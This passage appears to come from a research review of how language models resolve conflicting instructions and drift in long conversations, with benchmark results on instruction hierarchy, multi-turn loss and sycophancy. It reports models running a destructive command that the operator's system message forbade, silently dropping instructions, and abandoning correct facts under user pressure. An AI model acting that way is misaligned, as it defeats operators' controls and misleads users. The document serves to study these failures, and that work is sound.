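Closed frontier models usually follow the system message when a user contradicts it. McCauley and colleagues ran the 499 scenarios of this kind in *IH-Benchmark* on 32 model configurations, 19 closed and 13 open-weight. The average compliance rate was 84.6%, with closed models at 88.7% and open-weight models at 78.6%. GPT-5.4 scored 98.3%, Claude Opus 4.6 93.1% and Qwen 3 235B 60.4%. When the user's request was compatible with the system message, the average was 96.6%, so the conflict accounts for most of the failures.

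Compliance depended heavily on the rule. Models kept to rules about permitted topics and opinions 93.8% of the time. They obeyed a ban on one tool 89.5% of the time but a ban on all tools only 53.2% of the time. They followed rules slightly more often when the user directly asked them to break the rule (85.8% on average) than when the request conflicted with it indirectly (83.1%). For instance, if the system message forbids the word "example", a user can directly ask the model to say it or can innocently ask for "a couple of examples".

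The scoring also helps explain why the strictest wording of a rule did worse than the middle one in this test. The strictest wording required the model to refuse using a set phrase, and a reply without that phrase failed even if it followed the original rule. The lower score therefore doesn't show that models broke the original rule more often.

Coding agents must also follow a project's file of standing rules. *OctoBench* includes a separate set of 32 coding tasks, each with one contradiction between two of three sources: the system message, the user's request and the project file. The tasks included no instruction about which source should win. A language model judged which source each agent had followed.

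When the project file conflicted with another instruction, models usually followed the other instruction. Across eight models, they chose the user's request over the project file in 67% to 96% of cases and the system message over the project file in 61% to 94%. The split was much closer when the system message conflicted with the user's request. Gemini 3 Pro followed the system message 60.4% of the time and Claude Opus 4.5 55.3%, while Doubao-Seed-1.8 had the lowest rate, at 36.0%.

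No model seems to have ranked system and user instructions the same way in every case. ChatGLM-4.6 always obeyed a system message that banned emoji, even though the user asked for lots of them. But when the user asked for a command that discards a programmer's recent work, it ran the command every time, although the system message forbade it. Six of the other models never ran the command, but several of those six exceeded a 300-word limit in most or all cases when the user wanted a detailed explanation.

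These percentages come from very few runs. Each task ran three times per model, and many single-scenario figures are multiples of one sixth, which suggests about six runs each. One different outcome would then change a scenario's figure by 17 points. The overall rates are far below those in *IH-Benchmark*, but the rules differ. A company that bans emoji may care much less about the ban than one that forbids a destructive command.

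Following the system message is not always the most helpful response either. In one scenario, the system message required English, but the user asked for Chinese and said they could not read English. Only Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept to English. It explained that its rules required this, so the user at least knew why and could look for help elsewhere.

### Separating position, role and label

Earlier tests treated the source of an instruction as a single factor. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) point out that the source determines an instruction's position, role and wording. A system message comes first in the input, the chat template marks it with a special role, and its text usually reads like a policy. When a model ignores a system message, any of these could be the reason.

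WHOWINS is a set of 1,080 scenarios in which the instructions keep the same wording but reach the model in different ways. Each scenario has a task and up to five instructions that no reply can satisfy together. The instructions might name different tools to call first, folders to write to, output formats or orders for three steps. In some scenarios, one instruction tells the model to carry out an action and another tells it to decline. A program identifies which instruction the reply followed, so the results don't depend on a model judge.

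The study covers 14 models, all open-weight. Twelve are Qwen models with 0.6 billion to 122 billion parameters, and two are OpenAI's gpt-oss models. Each Qwen model ran with reasoning on and off, while the gpt-oss models always reason. The resulting 26 set-ups produced 1,887,356 scored replies.

In one trial, five sources each required a different spelling for the field names in a program's output. The table lists the sources in the order the model received them.

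| Source | Required spelling | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operator's policy, in the system message | camelCase | accountNumber |
| Project settings, in the same system message | PascalCase | AccountNumber |
| User's message | kebab-case | account-number |
| Output of a tool that reads settings | SCREAMING_SNAKE_CASE | ACCOUNT_NUMBER |
| Saved note from an earlier session | snake_case | account_number |

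The operator is the company that deploys the model. The task itself came between the tool's output and the saved note.

Qwen3-8B, with reasoning off, used SCREAMING_SNAKE_CASE, as the settings tool had instructed. That instruction had neither the highest rank nor the first or last place in the prompt. But the model called the tool again before answering and got the same line back, so the instruction was the most recent text in its input when it wrote the field names. The model may have followed it for that reason or because it gave special weight to settings, and one trial is not enough to determine which.

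Laddha and colleagues therefore repeated such conflicts with the sources in different orders. They also assigned each option to each source equally often, so that a model's tendency to use snake_case, for example, would not skew the results toward one source. Their main percentages cover only decided replies, those that followed exactly one source's instruction.

### Order within and between messages

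Moving two conflicting instructions from one message into separate messages can change which one wins. Laddha and colleagues tested an instruction from the user against a conflicting one from a saved note. When both were in the same message as the task, the first one won in 72% to 95% of replies that had a clear winner, depending on the set-up. When each had its own message, the first one won in 23% to 63% of such replies.

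Moving the two conflicting lines from one message into separate messages made the first line win less often. Its share of wins fell from 85% to 26% for Qwen3-14B with reasoning off, and from 76% to 53% for gpt-oss-20b, for which order then hardly mattered. The system message followed the same pattern as other single messages. When it contained both the operator's policy and the project settings, the second line won only 11% to 36% of the time.

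One possible explanation is that a new message looks like an update, while two lines in one message look like parts of a single request. The first half of this is supported by the effect of the task's position. With reasoning off, Qwen3-14B followed the later of two messages 96% of the time when that message came after the task, but 75% of the time when both messages came before the task. An instruction that comes after the task may look like a correction to it. The explanation doesn't account for why the first line of a single message wins so often, since people also correct themselves within a message.

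If someone adds a new rule at the bottom of a long prompt but leaves in an old rule that conflicts with it, these models will usually follow the old one. The test lines were short and didn't say "instead" or "ignore the rule above", so an explicit correction might work better.

### How the operator's instruction fares

Model families differed most in how they treated the operator's instruction. The table shows how often the first of two conflicting instructions won. "Ordinary" instructions came from the user, a tool or a saved note, and the second instruction always came from one of those three sources.

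| Earlier instruction | Qwen 3 | Qwen 3.5 | gpt-oss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary, decided replies | 11–31% | 19–40% | 42–49% |
| Operator or project settings, decided replies | 6–17% | 12–42% | 63–76% |
| Operator or project settings, all usable replies | 5–14% | 9–35% | 35–51% |

An instruction in the system message did even worse than an ordinary early instruction in Qwen 3, but much better in gpt-oss. This is consistent with OpenAI having trained gpt-oss to rank system messages above developer messages, which hold the operator's text, and developer messages above user messages. But the two model families also differ in their chat templates and other training, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of teaching a hierarchy.

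The last row includes replies that followed none of the instructions and counts them as losses for the operator. This greatly lowers the gpt-oss figures because those models took no relevant action in 18% to 23% of their replies, most often asking for missing content instead. The larger model still followed the operator in about half of all usable replies.

Qwen 3 235B scored 60.4% in *IH-Benchmark*, higher than the Qwen models in WHOWINS. Model size and test design may explain the difference. Qwen 3 235B is much larger than any Qwen 3 model in WHOWINS. In *IH-Benchmark*, a model can often keep a rule by refusing the user's request, whereas in most WHOWINS scenarios it must carry out the operator's version of the task instead of someone else's. When *IH-Benchmark* stated the rule in its simplest form and the user challenged it directly, Qwen 3 235B complied only 33.1% of the time.

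Laddha and colleagues next tested whether the system role itself makes a difference. They sent the same policy, beginning "Operator policy for this deployment", either in the real system message or as text in a user message. If models give weight to the role, they should follow the policy more often when it is in the real system message.

In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, the real system message did worse than a copy of the policy in the user message in all 26 set-ups, by 6 to 49 points, when the policy came first. The role may not be the cause, because all three families' chat templates put the list of available tools in the system or developer message. The real policy therefore sat beside that list, while the copy in the user message came after it. Formatting tasks had no tools to list, and the real system message did not do significantly worse in any of those set-ups.

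For gpt-oss, the role clearly had an effect of its own. When the policy came last, it won 88% of the time in a developer message but only 54% to 63% of the time as labeled text in a user message. The words and the position were the same, and only the role differed. For Qwen 3, the same comparison ranged from 17 points worse in the system role to 3 points better. Moving the real system message from first to last place helped Qwen 3 far more, by 20 to 48 points, although the policy still won a majority in only three of ten set-ups. (Qwen 3.5's template does not allow a late system message.)

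Claims of authority in the text can influence a model more than the difference between system and user roles does. According to Laddha and colleagues, *Control Illusion* (Geng and colleagues, 2026) found this effect in a study of six models, using social cues such as "CEO requires" placed in one user message. *IHEval*, a 2025 test of 13 models, also found that models often failed to follow the hierarchy across system messages, user messages, conversation history and tool output.

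Real system messages are longer than the single lines in most of these trials. In 50 of the scenarios, Laddha and colleagues placed each instruction inside realistic text, such as a system message of about 200 words. The operator's success rate fell from 76% to 46% for gpt-oss-20b and from 85% to 70% for gpt-oss-120b. Some Qwen set-ups improved and others got worse. The added text changed the length and surrounding content as well as the realism, so the cause of the drop is unclear, but the one-line trials probably overstate how often gpt-oss follows the operator in real use.

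### When three or more instructions conflict

An agent may have to deal with more than two conflicting instructions, as in the five-spelling trial. A developer might hope to predict the winner by testing the instructions two at a time. This works if the model satisfies Luce's choice axiom, a rule from the mathematical study of choice. The axiom says that the odds between two options stay the same whatever other options are available. Each option then has a fixed strength s, and

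P(option i wins) = sᵢ ÷ (sum of the strengths of all options present)

Suppose the operator asks for camelCase, the user asks for snake_case and a saved note specifies kebab-case, and these instructions have strengths of 7, 7 and 3. In two-way conflicts, camelCase beats snake_case half the time (7 ÷ 14), and each beats kebab-case 70% of the time (7 ÷ 10). When all three conflict, camelCase and snake_case should each win 41% of the time (7 ÷ 17) and kebab-case 18% (3 ÷ 17).

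But a model need not satisfy the axiom. Laddha and colleagues describe two imaginary models that produce exactly those two-way results and behave differently when all three instructions are present. For each reply, the model draws a complete order of preference at random and follows the highest instruction available. With the spellings filled in, the probabilities are:

| Order of preference | Model A | Model B |
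| --- | --- | --- |
| camelCase, snake_case, kebab-case | 50% | 20% |
| snake_case, camelCase, kebab-case | 20% | 50% |
| kebab-case, snake_case, camelCase | 30% | 0% |
| kebab-case, camelCase, snake_case | 0% | 30% |

Model A chooses camelCase over snake_case only when the first order comes up, which is half the time. Model B does so with the first and fourth orders, which together also come up half the time. Both models choose camelCase over kebab-case 70% of the time, and snake_case over kebab-case 70% of the time. But with all three present, Model A uses camelCase 50% of the time and snake_case 20%, while Model B uses camelCase 20% of the time and snake_case 50%. Both use kebab-case 30% of the time, whereas the axiom predicts 18%. More two-way tests could not distinguish the models, because both give the same results in those tests.

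Results from two-way conflicts predicted the outcomes of larger ones better for some model families than for others. Laddha and colleagues fitted several formulas to the two-way results and used them to forecast conflicts among three and five sources. A forecast scored 0% if it was no better than giving every instruction an equal chance, and 100% if it matched the results observed for each combination and order of sources. A formula based only on the order of the instructions and whether each came before or after the task scored 60% to 76% for Qwen 3, but only 6% to 32% for gpt-oss.

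Including the position of the task improved the forecasts in all 26 set-ups. Giving each source its own strength, as in Luce's formula, helped both gpt-oss models and ten of the 14 Qwen 3.5 set-ups, but only three of the ten Qwen 3 set-ups. This fits the two-way results, in which Qwen 3 responded mostly to order.

Even a forecast based on the observed results for each combination and order would be right about the winner in only 44% to 70% of replies. The outcome also depends on the particular task, the task's position in the prompt, and chance. A developer whose agent reads five sources would need to test them together, on several tasks and more than once.

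Agreement between sources added little to an instruction's chance of winning. When the sources split into two unequal groups, the larger group's instruction won 66% to 75% of decided replies, usually within a few percentage points of the rate predicted from the two-way results.

### Noticing a conflict and mentioning it

Replies rarely indicate that the model has dropped an instruction. In WHOWINS, between 0.14% and 2.92% of decided replies to two-way conflicts flagged the conflict or hedged. The gpt-oss models did so most often.

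The true rate could be somewhat higher, because a program searched the replies for fixed phrases and would miss unusual wording. The figure also leaves out replies in which a model asked a question instead of acting. Many of the tasks called for an action rather than a written answer, which may have made a written explanation less likely.

Models sometimes don't mention a contradiction even though they can recognize it. *ConInstruct* (He et al.) tested both recognizing and reporting contradictions in 18 models, seven of them closed. It took 100 detailed requests for emails, stories, plans and similar texts, and added constraints that contradicted existing ones. Each conflict was within a single user request, so the instruction hierarchy could not settle it.

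The best models did well when He and colleagues asked them directly whether a request contained a conflict. The researchers used the F1 score, which combines the share of real conflicts a model finds with the share of its reported conflicts that are real. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 91.5%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 87.3% and GPT-4o 84.9%, compared with 49.4% for random guessing.

The same models mentioned conflicts much less often when He and colleagues simply asked them to carry out the requests. When the instructions contained one or two conflicts, GPT-4o wrote the text without mentioning them in 97.5% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 alerted the user most often, but in only 45% of cases. These were made up of 36% in which it asked for clarification and 9% in which it resolved the conflict itself and said so.

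GPT-4o may have missed some of the conflicts it didn't mention, because a request for an email, unlike a direct question, doesn't tell it to look for them. Some conflicts are also harder to detect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 92.7% when both constraints were of the same kind, such as two lengths, but 74.6% when they were of different kinds, such as a required phrase that clashed with the required tone. The Claude models and GPT-4o were more likely to mention conflicts when a request contained more of them, perhaps because they were then harder to miss.

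Claude Sonnet 4.5's 45% is far higher than any figure in WHOWINS, but the difference could come from the models, the tasks or the counting method. The closed models in *ConInstruct* are also old. None of these studies shows how often the newest closed models flag an ordinary conflict.

The training that Wallace and colleagues proposed could discourage models from mentioning conflicts, because it rewards them for replying as though the lower-ranked instruction did not exist. That makes sense when the instruction is an attempt at manipulation, but is less helpful when a programmer has made a reasonable request and doesn't know about the company's rule. Hierarchy training is unlikely to be the main reason models stay silent, though, since gpt-oss had such training and flagged conflicts more often than Qwen. A more general explanation may be that raters and automatic checks tend to favor a finished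 answer over a question, but none of these experiments tested that.

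## Follow-up instructions in a long conversation

Suppose a user asks for detailed explanations, reads three long replies and then types "No, make it shorter from now on." The correction is clear, and it comes last, which usually makes a model more likely to follow an instruction given in a separate message. But the model's next input still contains the request for detail and three long replies marked as the model's own.

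Those replies matter because language models continue patterns, as GPT-3 did with its users' worked examples. Here, the model has three examples of a long reply and one short message asking for something else. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) saw signs of this in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* when they replaced each earlier reply in real conversations with a one-sentence summary. The median length of new replies fell by about 25% across four models. With the full replies in the input, the models sometimes repeated old material instead of addressing the latest message.

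### An instruction against a run of contrary examples

Camassa and Shiller (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, measured how long a pattern must run before a model follows it instead of an instruction. Each test conversation starts with an instruction for all later answers, such as to answer "USA" to every question. The next 1 to 50 questions have scripted replies that all break the instruction in the same way, for example by answering "EU". These replies appear in the conversation as the model's own. The model then answers one more question without a script, and the researchers check whether it follows the instruction or the pattern.

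Five of the instructions asked for a fixed phrase. Eight others set a task, such as translating each question into Russian when the scripted replies had translated them into French. The table shows how often models followed the instruction, averaged over 12 conversation lengths. It also gives the number of contrary examples at which that rate first fell to 50% or below.

| Model | Fixed phrase | Examples to reach 50% | Task | Examples to reach 50% |
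| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | never | 70% | 22 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89% | 50 | 57% | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 16 | 67% | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41% | 8 | 62% | 16 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26% | 3 | 32% | 4 |
| Kimi K2 | 13% | 2 | 54% | 11 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 11% | 2 | 22% | 3 |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 10% | 1 | 57% | 43 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 8% | 2 | 38% | 6 |
| Qwen3 30B | 4% | 2 | 42% | 6 |
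| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 1 | 19% | 2 |
| Hermes 4 70B | 2% | 1 | 4% | 1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1% | 1 | 32% | 6 |

With fixed phrases, nine of the 13 models followed the instruction no more than 50% of the time by the third contrary example. Llama 3.3 still followed it 95% of the time after 50 examples, and Camassa and Shiller could not explain why. Neither IFBench scores nor scores on difficult science questions predicted which models would keep following the instruction. On tasks, models with higher IFBench scores tended to do better, though the correlation fell just short of statistical significance.

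Claude Opus 4.6's 49% is misleading because Opus wrote the true or agreeable sentence, such as "The earth is round" or "I love being helpful", about nine times out of ten, whether the instruction or the pattern called for it. It followed the instruction 87% of the time when the instruction called for such a sentence and the pattern called for its opposite, but 6% of the time when the two were reversed.

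### Why task instructions last longer

All the models except the two Llamas followed task instructions more often than fixed-phrase ones. This may be because a task makes the model read each question, or because the replies differ from one another, so the pattern is less obvious. Camassa and Shiller distinguished between these explanations with two further tests on GPT-5.2, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3.

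In one test, the models had to label each question "science" or "humanities", while the scripted replies always said "economics". This task requires reading the question but produces one-word replies. The models followed the instruction 43% of the time on average, barely more than the 39% for "USA" against "EU". In the other test, they had to ignore the question and write a few sentences about a random animal after scripted replies about geography, or about geography after scripted replies about animals. They followed the instruction 57% and 69% of the time in the two versions, compared with 55% for the original tasks.

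Variety in the replies therefore seems to matter more than whether the model has to read the question. A model can produce another "EU" by copying an earlier reply, but no earlier reply contains the French translation of a new question. Llama 3.3 is an exception that isn't visible in the averages. It did much worse with random facts (51% and 73%) than with "USA" (99%), so the support for this explanation comes from the other two models.

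### Flagging the examples and adding reasoning

A warning about the scripted replies helped some models. Camassa and Shiller told six models that the earlier answers would be scripted, that the scripting would stop at some point, and that they should then take care to answer "USA". Gemma 3 12B's rate rose from 14% to 54% and Gemma 3 27B's from 8% to 35%, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash gained less than ten points each. Llama 3.3 fell from 100% to 52%. Camassa and Shiller attribute this drop to the small sample, but they ran 15 trials at each conversation length, so chance is unlikely to explain a drop this large. The warning named the forbidden pattern, which may have made "EU" more likely.

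Reasoning had a larger effect. On tasks, it raised GPT-5.2's rate from 57% to 92% and Hermes 4's from 4% to 60%. On fixed phrases, Hermes 4 rose from 2% to 68%, and GPT-5.2 reached 64% from a baseline that the paper gives as both 10% and 17%. Asking models before the last question to predict their behavior had mixed results. GPT-5.2 rose from 10% to 33% on fixed phrases, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 41% to 14%.

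Hermes 4's written reasoning shows two quite different failures. In one case, the reasoning concluded that the answer should be "USA", but the model answered "EU". In another, after 43 French translations, the reasoning concluded that the user must have wanted French and had written "Russian" by mistake. This inference is fairly sensible, because someone who wanted Russian would probably have complained much earlier. Some responses that the test counts as failures may therefore be reasonable guesses about what the user accepts.

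A real correction also has an advantage over these instructions because it comes after the contrary examples instead of before them. The figures probably overstate how hard it is to get one shorter reply. They are more relevant to a request for shorter replies "from now on", because if the model slips back into a long reply and the user doesn't object, that reply becomes a contrary example more recent than the correction.

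### The same task in one message or several

Many follow-up messages only add details. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested whether models can combine such details. They took 600 tasks that models usually receive in one message and split each across several messages. In one example, the simulated user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. Later messages add that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that two melt every 15 minutes. Eight melt each hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. A model that answers before the user mentions melting will say three hours, and must then abandon that answer.

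The tasks covered programming, database queries, commands to other software, arithmetic, captions for tables and summaries of documents. Fifteen models attempted each task ten times in each of three forms: the original message, its pieces as a list in a single message, and its pieces sent one message at a time.

Every model did worse on every type of task when the pieces arrived separately, and the average loss was 39% of the original score. GPT-4.1, for example, fell from 93.0 to 46.0 on database queries and from 91.7 to 70.7 on arithmetic. Models kept 95% of their original score when they received the pieces as a list, so the rewording can explain only a little of the loss. In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, performance fell even when a task was split over just two messages.

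Laban and colleagues divided the loss into lower aptitude and higher unreliability. They defined aptitude as a model's 90th-percentile score over its ten attempts at a task, and unreliability as the gap between its 90th and 10th percentiles. If a model scores 90 on a good attempt and 70 on a bad one, its aptitude is 90 and its unreliability is 20. Splitting up the task lowered aptitude by 16% on average but raised unreliability by 112%.

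The split between aptitude and unreliability depends partly on how they are measured. Four of the six task types are pass or fail. On these, a model that succeeds in two to eight of its ten attempts has an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100. If its successes fall from eight to three, neither number changes, although the model has become much worse at the task. The result does show that models could still solve many of the tasks, but that any one conversation might fail.

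Laban and colleagues found that models often guessed the missing details, answered in full too early and then relied too heavily on that answer. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others. Their replies were 33% longer on average, which left more room for assumptions. The two models tested on translation showed no clear drop in performance when they translated a document a few sentences at a time, probably because a new sentence rarely changes the translation of the earlier ones.

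*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes more of the loss to misunderstanding between model and user. The simulated users never corrected a wrong assumption. A real person who read "three hours" might reply that the snowballs are melting. Rewriting the user's messages to state their intention explicitly recovered much of the lost performance. But real users also change their minds and leave things out, so losses in ordinary use could be smaller or larger than in the simulation.

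### Results on newer models

Laban's team later repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* gives the new loss in accuracy as 33%, down from 39%. Results improved most on Python programming, where some models lost only 10% to 20%.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, ran the same six kinds of task on five models. On a 100-point scale, GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points when the task came in pieces, Grok 4.5 lost 16.4, GPT-4o 19.3, DeepSeek V3.2 21.1 and Qwen3-14B 22.4. These losses are in points, not percentages of the original score, so they cannot be compared directly with the 39%. GPT-4o allows a fairer comparison because it was also in the original experiment, where it lost about 28 points, so some of the apparent progress may come from differences in set-up, such as less randomness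 in the replies.

Other tests of recent systems also show losses. In *ToolTurns* (2026), where agents handle requests that build on one another, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on the first request and 68.6% on the second follow-up. The scoring may account for some of the drop, because the judge did not see tool results from earlier requests. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation* (2026) found that letting a model search documents did not remove the problem. The search method with the best single-message score (50.6) lost 6.8 points when it searched using all the user's messages and 9.9 when it used only the latest one.

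### Forgotten, superseded and one-time instructions

When instructions change during a conversation, a model can make three errors. Suppose a shop owner asks for product descriptions of up to 100 words, with prices in euros. After two descriptions, she says, "Make them shorter from now on, 50 words at most." For the lamp, she adds, "Write this one in French." Then she types, "Now the chair."

The description of the chair should be in English, have no more than 50 words and give the price in euros. If it gives the price in dollars, the model has not applied an earlier instruction. If it has 90 words, the model has followed a length instruction that was later replaced. If it is in French, the model has kept applying an instruction that was meant to be used once. A compliance score might count all three as the same failure, but they need different corrections. Telling the model "Remember my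 earlier instructions" could fix the price but might make the length worse, because the replaced length instruction is also an earlier one.

The best evidence on forgetting comes from *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026), which collected instructions from real conversations, such as "Don't use any pronouns", and tested 11 models in conversations of 50 user messages. With one instruction, given at the start, average accuracy fell by 26% between the first reply and the last. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, lost no more than 12%. When a conversation exceeded a model's maximum input, the test kept only part of it, so a few of these failures may have happened because the instruction had been cut rather than forgotten.

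Accuracy fell by 38% when models received three instructions at the start and by 63% when they received them one at a time. More instructions are harder to follow even in a single message. In *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025) found that Llama 3.3 70B followed 88% of instructions when given two and 66% when given ten. But the number of instructions cannot fully explain the larger drop, because models in *SEQUOR* did worse once the third instruction had arrived than if they had received all three at the start.

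*SWE-IF* (2025) found a different result in programming tasks. Models followed instructions slightly more often when they revised a program over several messages than when they received every instruction at once. They followed the latest instruction most often, perhaps because they had only one change to make with each message.

Canaverde and colleagues also tested replacing the current instruction every five or ten messages. Accuracy returned to its initial level at each replacement, so models rarely kept following an instruction that had just been replaced. Accuracy then fell faster than it had after the first message. This fits the results on contrary examples, since the conversation by then contained replies written under older instructions. But the score records only whether a reply follows the current instruction, so it doesn't show whether a model returned to an older instruction or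 only stopped following the new one.

Some benchmarks look at revisions more closely. *MultiChallenge Update*, by Gupta, Siegel and Ayestaran, lists keeping to an instruction and reliably editing successive versions of a text as separate abilities. *AFVE-Bench* (2026) covers replies that make the requested change but still describe the version they replaced. For example, if the shop owner removes a discount, a description that calls the chair "no longer discounted" mentions an offer customers never saw.

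None of these benchmarks appears to score one-time instructions separately, but Huang and colleagues describe a related case. A user asked for code using UMAP, a method for drawing a simplified map of complex data, and later wrote "use t-SNE instead", naming another such method. The model kept a distance setting from the UMAP code, which caused a bug. It wrote correct code when the researchers removed its earlier reply from the input.

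Users do not always say how long an instruction should last. "Write this one in French" is clear, but "Write it in French" might also apply to the user's next request. *RankJudge* (2026) sensibly requires the model to keep applying instructions about content without a reminder, and to ask the user if a later question truly conflicts with them.

### Whether starting a new conversation helps

Laban and colleagues advise users to start a new conversation when one goes wrong. Their results support this, provided the user includes all the requirements in the new conversation. The table gives average scores on four of the task types.

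| How the model received the task | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In pieces | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| In pieces, then all repeated in a final message | 76.6 | 66.5 |
| All pieces in one message, new conversation | 90.9 | 84.4 |

Repeating the requirements in the old conversation closed about half of the gap. In the last two rows, the model received every detail in one message, so the remaining gap of 14 to 18 points probably comes from the earlier exchange, including the model's own wrong answers.

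The earlier replies are not always harmful, though. Li and colleagues kept the user's messages but replaced every earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged", then had the model write its final answer again. The average score rose only from 55.0 to 57.7. Scores rose by 22 points for commands to other software but fell by 13 points for programming, perhaps because the earlier code was useful.

On pass-or-fail tasks, the change turned 303 of 595 failures into successes but 195 of 1,329 successes into failures, so a fresh start makes much more sense after a bad answer than as a routine habit. Some answers would have changed on any second attempt, but in a check on 40 selected Qwen3-14B conversations, removing the replies raised the score by 36 points more than trying again did.

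Deleting individual replies would be harder for a user to get right. Li and colleagues took 237 conversations that had gone badly and replaced one reply at a time. In 63.7% of the conversations, at least one replacement improved the result, but most replacements made no difference, and knowing how recent a reply was barely helped predict its effect.

Starting a new conversation without any information from the old one is a bad idea unless the next question stands on its own. In the conversations that Huang and colleagues studied, 36.4% of users' later messages stood on their own. Deleting the whole history made replies substantially worse overall, but replacing the earlier replies with short summaries often worked better than keeping their full text.

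Laban and colleagues suggest asking the model to "consolidate everything I've told you so far" and pasting the resulting list into a new conversation. The user should check the list before pasting it, because the model may include its own assumptions or instructions that no longer apply. The shop owner's list should contain the 50-word limit and the prices in euros, but not the 100-word limit or the request for French.

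## When the user's opinion changes the answer

A user can change a model's answer without giving an instruction. The model may agree with them just because they state a belief, doubt a reply or describe something they did. Agreeing without evidence to justify it is sycophancy, which takes three main forms.

### Deference, capitulation and excessive approval

Deference occurs when a claim in the prompt changes the model's first answer. Capitulation occurs when the model abandons its answer because the user objects. Excessive approval occurs when the model endorses the user's conduct more strongly than the facts support. An invented example of each follows.

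| Form | The user writes | A sycophantic model replies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deference | How many moons does Mars have? I think it's three. | That's right, Mars has three moons. |
| Capitulation | No, I'm sure it's three. (The model has just said, correctly, that Mars has two.) | Sorry, you're right. Mars has three moons. |
| Excessive approval | I told my friend I was ill so I wouldn't have to help her move. Was that wrong? | Not at all. You were looking after yourself. |

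None of these users has asked for agreement. The first wants to know a number and says "I think", which leaves room for a correction if the guess is wrong. The second disputes a fact, which is a reason for the model to check its answer but not to abandon it. The third asks a question, and "yes, a little" would be a good answer. It would be different if someone asked for a speech defending white lies, because then the task would be to argue one side.

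A model can be too approving even when it contradicts the user. Someone who writes "I think I did something wrong" may hope to hear that they didn't. If the model reassures them without good reason, it disagrees with their stated belief but still tells them what they wanted to hear. A test that measures only agreement with explicit claims would miss this.

### The first experiments

Perez, Ringer and colleagues measured sycophancy in 2022 by putting an invented biography of the user before a question. The biography revealed a view, such as a political or philosophical one, and the researchers counted how often the model's answer matched it. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), which compares how such tests are designed, points out that these questions had no true answers and that the paper reported no results without a biography. A match could therefore mean that the model had adopted the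 user's view or that it would have given anyone the same answer.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants more broadly. They told the assistants they liked or disliked a text before asking for feedback on it, suggested wrong answers to factual questions, and attributed poems to the wrong poet to see whether the assistants would repeat the mistake. They also challenged correct answers by asking "Are you sure?", and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. That model is more than three years old, so the figure is mainly of historical interest, but later researchers have reused most of these tests.

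According to *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Sharma and colleagues included comparisons without pressure only in their single-message tests, so their challenge test had none. Many later tests share this weakness. A model may change some answers whenever it has to answer again, whatever the user says in between. If it changed 10% of its answers after a neutral "Please answer again" and 40% after "Are you sure?", only 30 of those 40 percentage points would be due to the challenge.

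### Repeated pressure

Users who disagree with a model may do so more than once. SYCON-Bench, which Hong, Byun and colleagues introduced in *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-Turn Dialogues* (2025), uses conversations in which the user presses a model five times. It records how long the model keeps its position and how often it switches. Larger models and models trained to reason generally resisted the pressure better. But SYCON-Bench also has no version of the conversation without pressure, so it cannot distinguish yielding to the user from ordinary inconsistency.

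*SPINE* (2026), which tests models in longer conversations, counts a model as collapsing under pressure only if its first reply stated the correct position, because a model cannot give up a correct answer it never had. Models resisted more when the user pressed for something unethical than when the user insisted on a false assumption. The paper suggests that training teaches models to refuse unethical requests but has no equivalent goal of holding on to a fact when a user keeps disputing it.

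How to interpret any result depends on how the pressure is worded. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026), the user pushes the same answer three times and ends with "Please, just tell me plainly: the answer is X, right?" In one condition, the user does nothing else. In 12 others, each message starts with a sentence containing a fallacy or an emotional appeal. The second and third messages contain no new evidence in any condition, so a model that rejects the user's answer after the first message has no better reason to accept it after the third.

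The most widely reported recent results come from *Can We Trust AI on Climate?*, which UNESCO and University College London presented at the COP31 climate conference in November 2026. Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026) describes a test of 15 models on answers they had initially got right. The researchers first simply disagreed, then claimed expertise, and then presented fabricated evidence. Every model gave way, and some went as far as endorsing the claim that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change. (Heath (2026), in *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information*, reports that every model confirmed false statements.)

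*AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back* (Das, 2026) reports that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points under sustained pressure. Every model gave way on some answers but kept others. A model that first answered all 100 questions on a test correctly and then lost 33 points would still get about two thirds right, which is a bad result for well-established science.

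In the report, roughly eight in ten of the answers that changed did so at the first sign of disagreement. This is a share of the changed answers, not of all answers. In the example with 100 answers, about 26 would change after the first objection and about seven after the claims of expertise and the fake evidence.

This doesn't show that a plain objection is more persuasive than evidence, because the later messages could change only the answers that had survived the first, which were probably the hardest to change. Giving way to fabricated evidence is also the least clear-cut failure of the three. A model that cannot look up a convincing but fake study may have some reason to take it seriously, whereas "I don't think that's right" gives it very little information.

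### Approval compared with human advice

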